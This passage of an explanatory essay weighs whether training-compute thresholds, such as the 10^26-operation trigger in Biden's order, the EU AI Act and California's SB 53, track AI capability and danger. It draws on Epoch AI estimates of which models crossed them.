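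Compute could still predict which of two models from the same period is more capable, and for a long time it did so fairly well. Epoch AI often has to estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, while the models' actual compute differed more than fiftyfold.

Epoch AI did not use this method for reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer. These steps use inference compute, the computation needed to run a model, and don't add to its training compute. OpenAI released the first such models in September 2024. Since then, the top score on Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for non-reasoning models. Some of the difference probably comes from extra training, which a threshold can count.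 Even so, the difference weakens the case for Heim and Koessler's expectation that improvements after the main training run would not let models skip generations.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) concluded in *The Price of Progress* that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had only been possible with models that cost more to use. However, Roodman and Bye (2026) found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, answering PhD-level science questions with 75 per cent accuracy cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent.

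This does not mean that training compute falls 13-fold a year, because Roodman and Bye measured the price of running a finished model, which depends on chip prices, the length of the model's answers and the seller's profit margin. They found that prices fall fastest soon after a model first reaches a given score, perhaps because competitors undercut a company charging a premium. Such competition does not change how many operations it took to train the model.

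Developers can make a model cheaper to run without reducing its training compute. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24 operations. Training one with 35 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes the same number, but the smaller model needs only half as much arithmetic to produce each token of an answer. If the two scored equally well, the smaller model would achieve that score at half the cost. A regulator who confused falling running costs with falling training compute, and so lowered the 10^26 threshold 13-fold a year, would reach 4.6 × 10^22 after three years, about 80 times lower than the efficiency estimate implies.

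Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, reduces the small model's training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists it among the ways developers could stay below a threshold. Someone still has to train the large model first, so the threshold could cover the large model but not the small one.

Public data no longer make clear whether the most capable models also used the most training compute. They consistently did when GPT-4 was a leading model, according to Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*. By November 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra topped Epoch AI's capability index, but the largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings is still that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Newer models may have used far more compute without their developers publishing the figure.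 The order's reporting requirements would have given the government the information to answer the question.

### Whether capability tracks danger

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33 per cent.

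The 9.5-point drop supports the critics, since a compute threshold would presumably have treated both versions alike. But even after Moonshot removed the most obviously dangerous material, the filtered model scored 48 points higher than its predecessor, keeping about five-sixths of the improvement. Hacking seems to depend heavily on general skill at programming and reasoning, so a regulator who watched for general capability would have looked at the right model.

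A score on a hacking test does not measure harm, and the filtered score is a doubtful guide now that the model has been released. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), so anyone with the right data can try to train the missing knowledge back in. Such fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original training run's compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

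General capability is a much worse guide to danger in biology and chemistry. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program that normally screens out toxic molecules. When researchers reversed that goal, it generated tens of thousands of harmful candidates in less than six hours. The order's biological threshold would not have covered MegaSyn, because it designs chemicals and was not trained mainly on biological sequences.

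That threshold also covered models that did not seem especially dangerous. One protein model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded it sixfold without clearly posing more risk than earlier models, according to Hooker. Heim and Koessler were themselves unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense in biology. Specialised biological tools use about a hundredth as much compute as general models, and their capabilities depend much more on data quality.

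### Which models crossed 10^26

xAI's Grok-3 was the first model known to have crossed the general threshold, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). xAI released it in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order. But the order also covered planned and ongoing training runs, and xAI almost certainly did much of the training while the order was in force.

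Epoch AI's estimates for several other models are much less certain:

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | No |
| o1 | December 2024 | No figure | Unknown |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Probably not |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | Possibly |
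| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Yes |

Both clear cases come from xAI. Epoch AI's likely range for Claude Opus 4 is 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so the model could fall on either side of the threshold. Anthropic would have known the actual figure, so this uncertainty would not have prevented it from complying.

The threshold covered Grok-3, as intended, since training it took nearly five times the reportable amount of compute. It probably didn't cover o1, an early reasoning model and arguably the more important development. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI built o1 on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, whose training took an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 operations. If the underlying model was similar in size, OpenAI would not have had to report o1 under the general threshold. A threshold of 10^25 operations would have covered o1 and most other leading models of the time.

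A higher threshold would have caught even less. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer, for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that a run of 10^27 operations would have needed at least 200,000 chips. He estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the time, and it needed many of them to serve customers and run experiments.

The threshold might not have stayed selective either. In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its alternative scenarios for 2027 ranged from 10 to 80 models. Officials would then have faced pressure to raise the threshold to limit the number of reports, even though better training methods gave them a reason to lower it.

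### What lawmakers chose next

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Epoch AI had identified 33 models above that level by mid-2025. Their developers must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties are heavier than those Biden's order tied to compute. They may also be heavier than defenders of compute thresholds wanted, since Heim and Koessler think compute alone should not decide which safeguards a model needs.

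The Act also includes several concessions to critics. A developer can argue that its model is safe despite exceeding the threshold, and the European Commission can classify a model below it as risky on other grounds. The Commission could use this power to cover a distilled model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, as the law firm Fenwick explained in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*. It can also change the threshold as training methods improve.

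California first considered SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 figure but mainly requires developers to publish information and report serious safety incidents. Defenders of compute thresholds recommend similarly light requirements because compute is a crude measure.

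SB 53 also addresses some of the critics' complaints. It counts the compute used to fine-tune a model, and it reserves its heaviest duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. State officials must review the definitions every year and recommend changes. The law does not count inference compute, so a model trained with less compute than the threshold can stay outside the law even if it uses a lot of compute to reason.

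Trump's June 2026 order, which set up the voluntary framework, relies on a capability benchmark instead of training compute. This is the kind of trigger critics wanted, because it is based on what a model can do and better training methods do not make it obsolete. The order also keeps the defenders' idea that the government should examine the most advanced models before release, but without the compulsory reports and the early notice that came with them.
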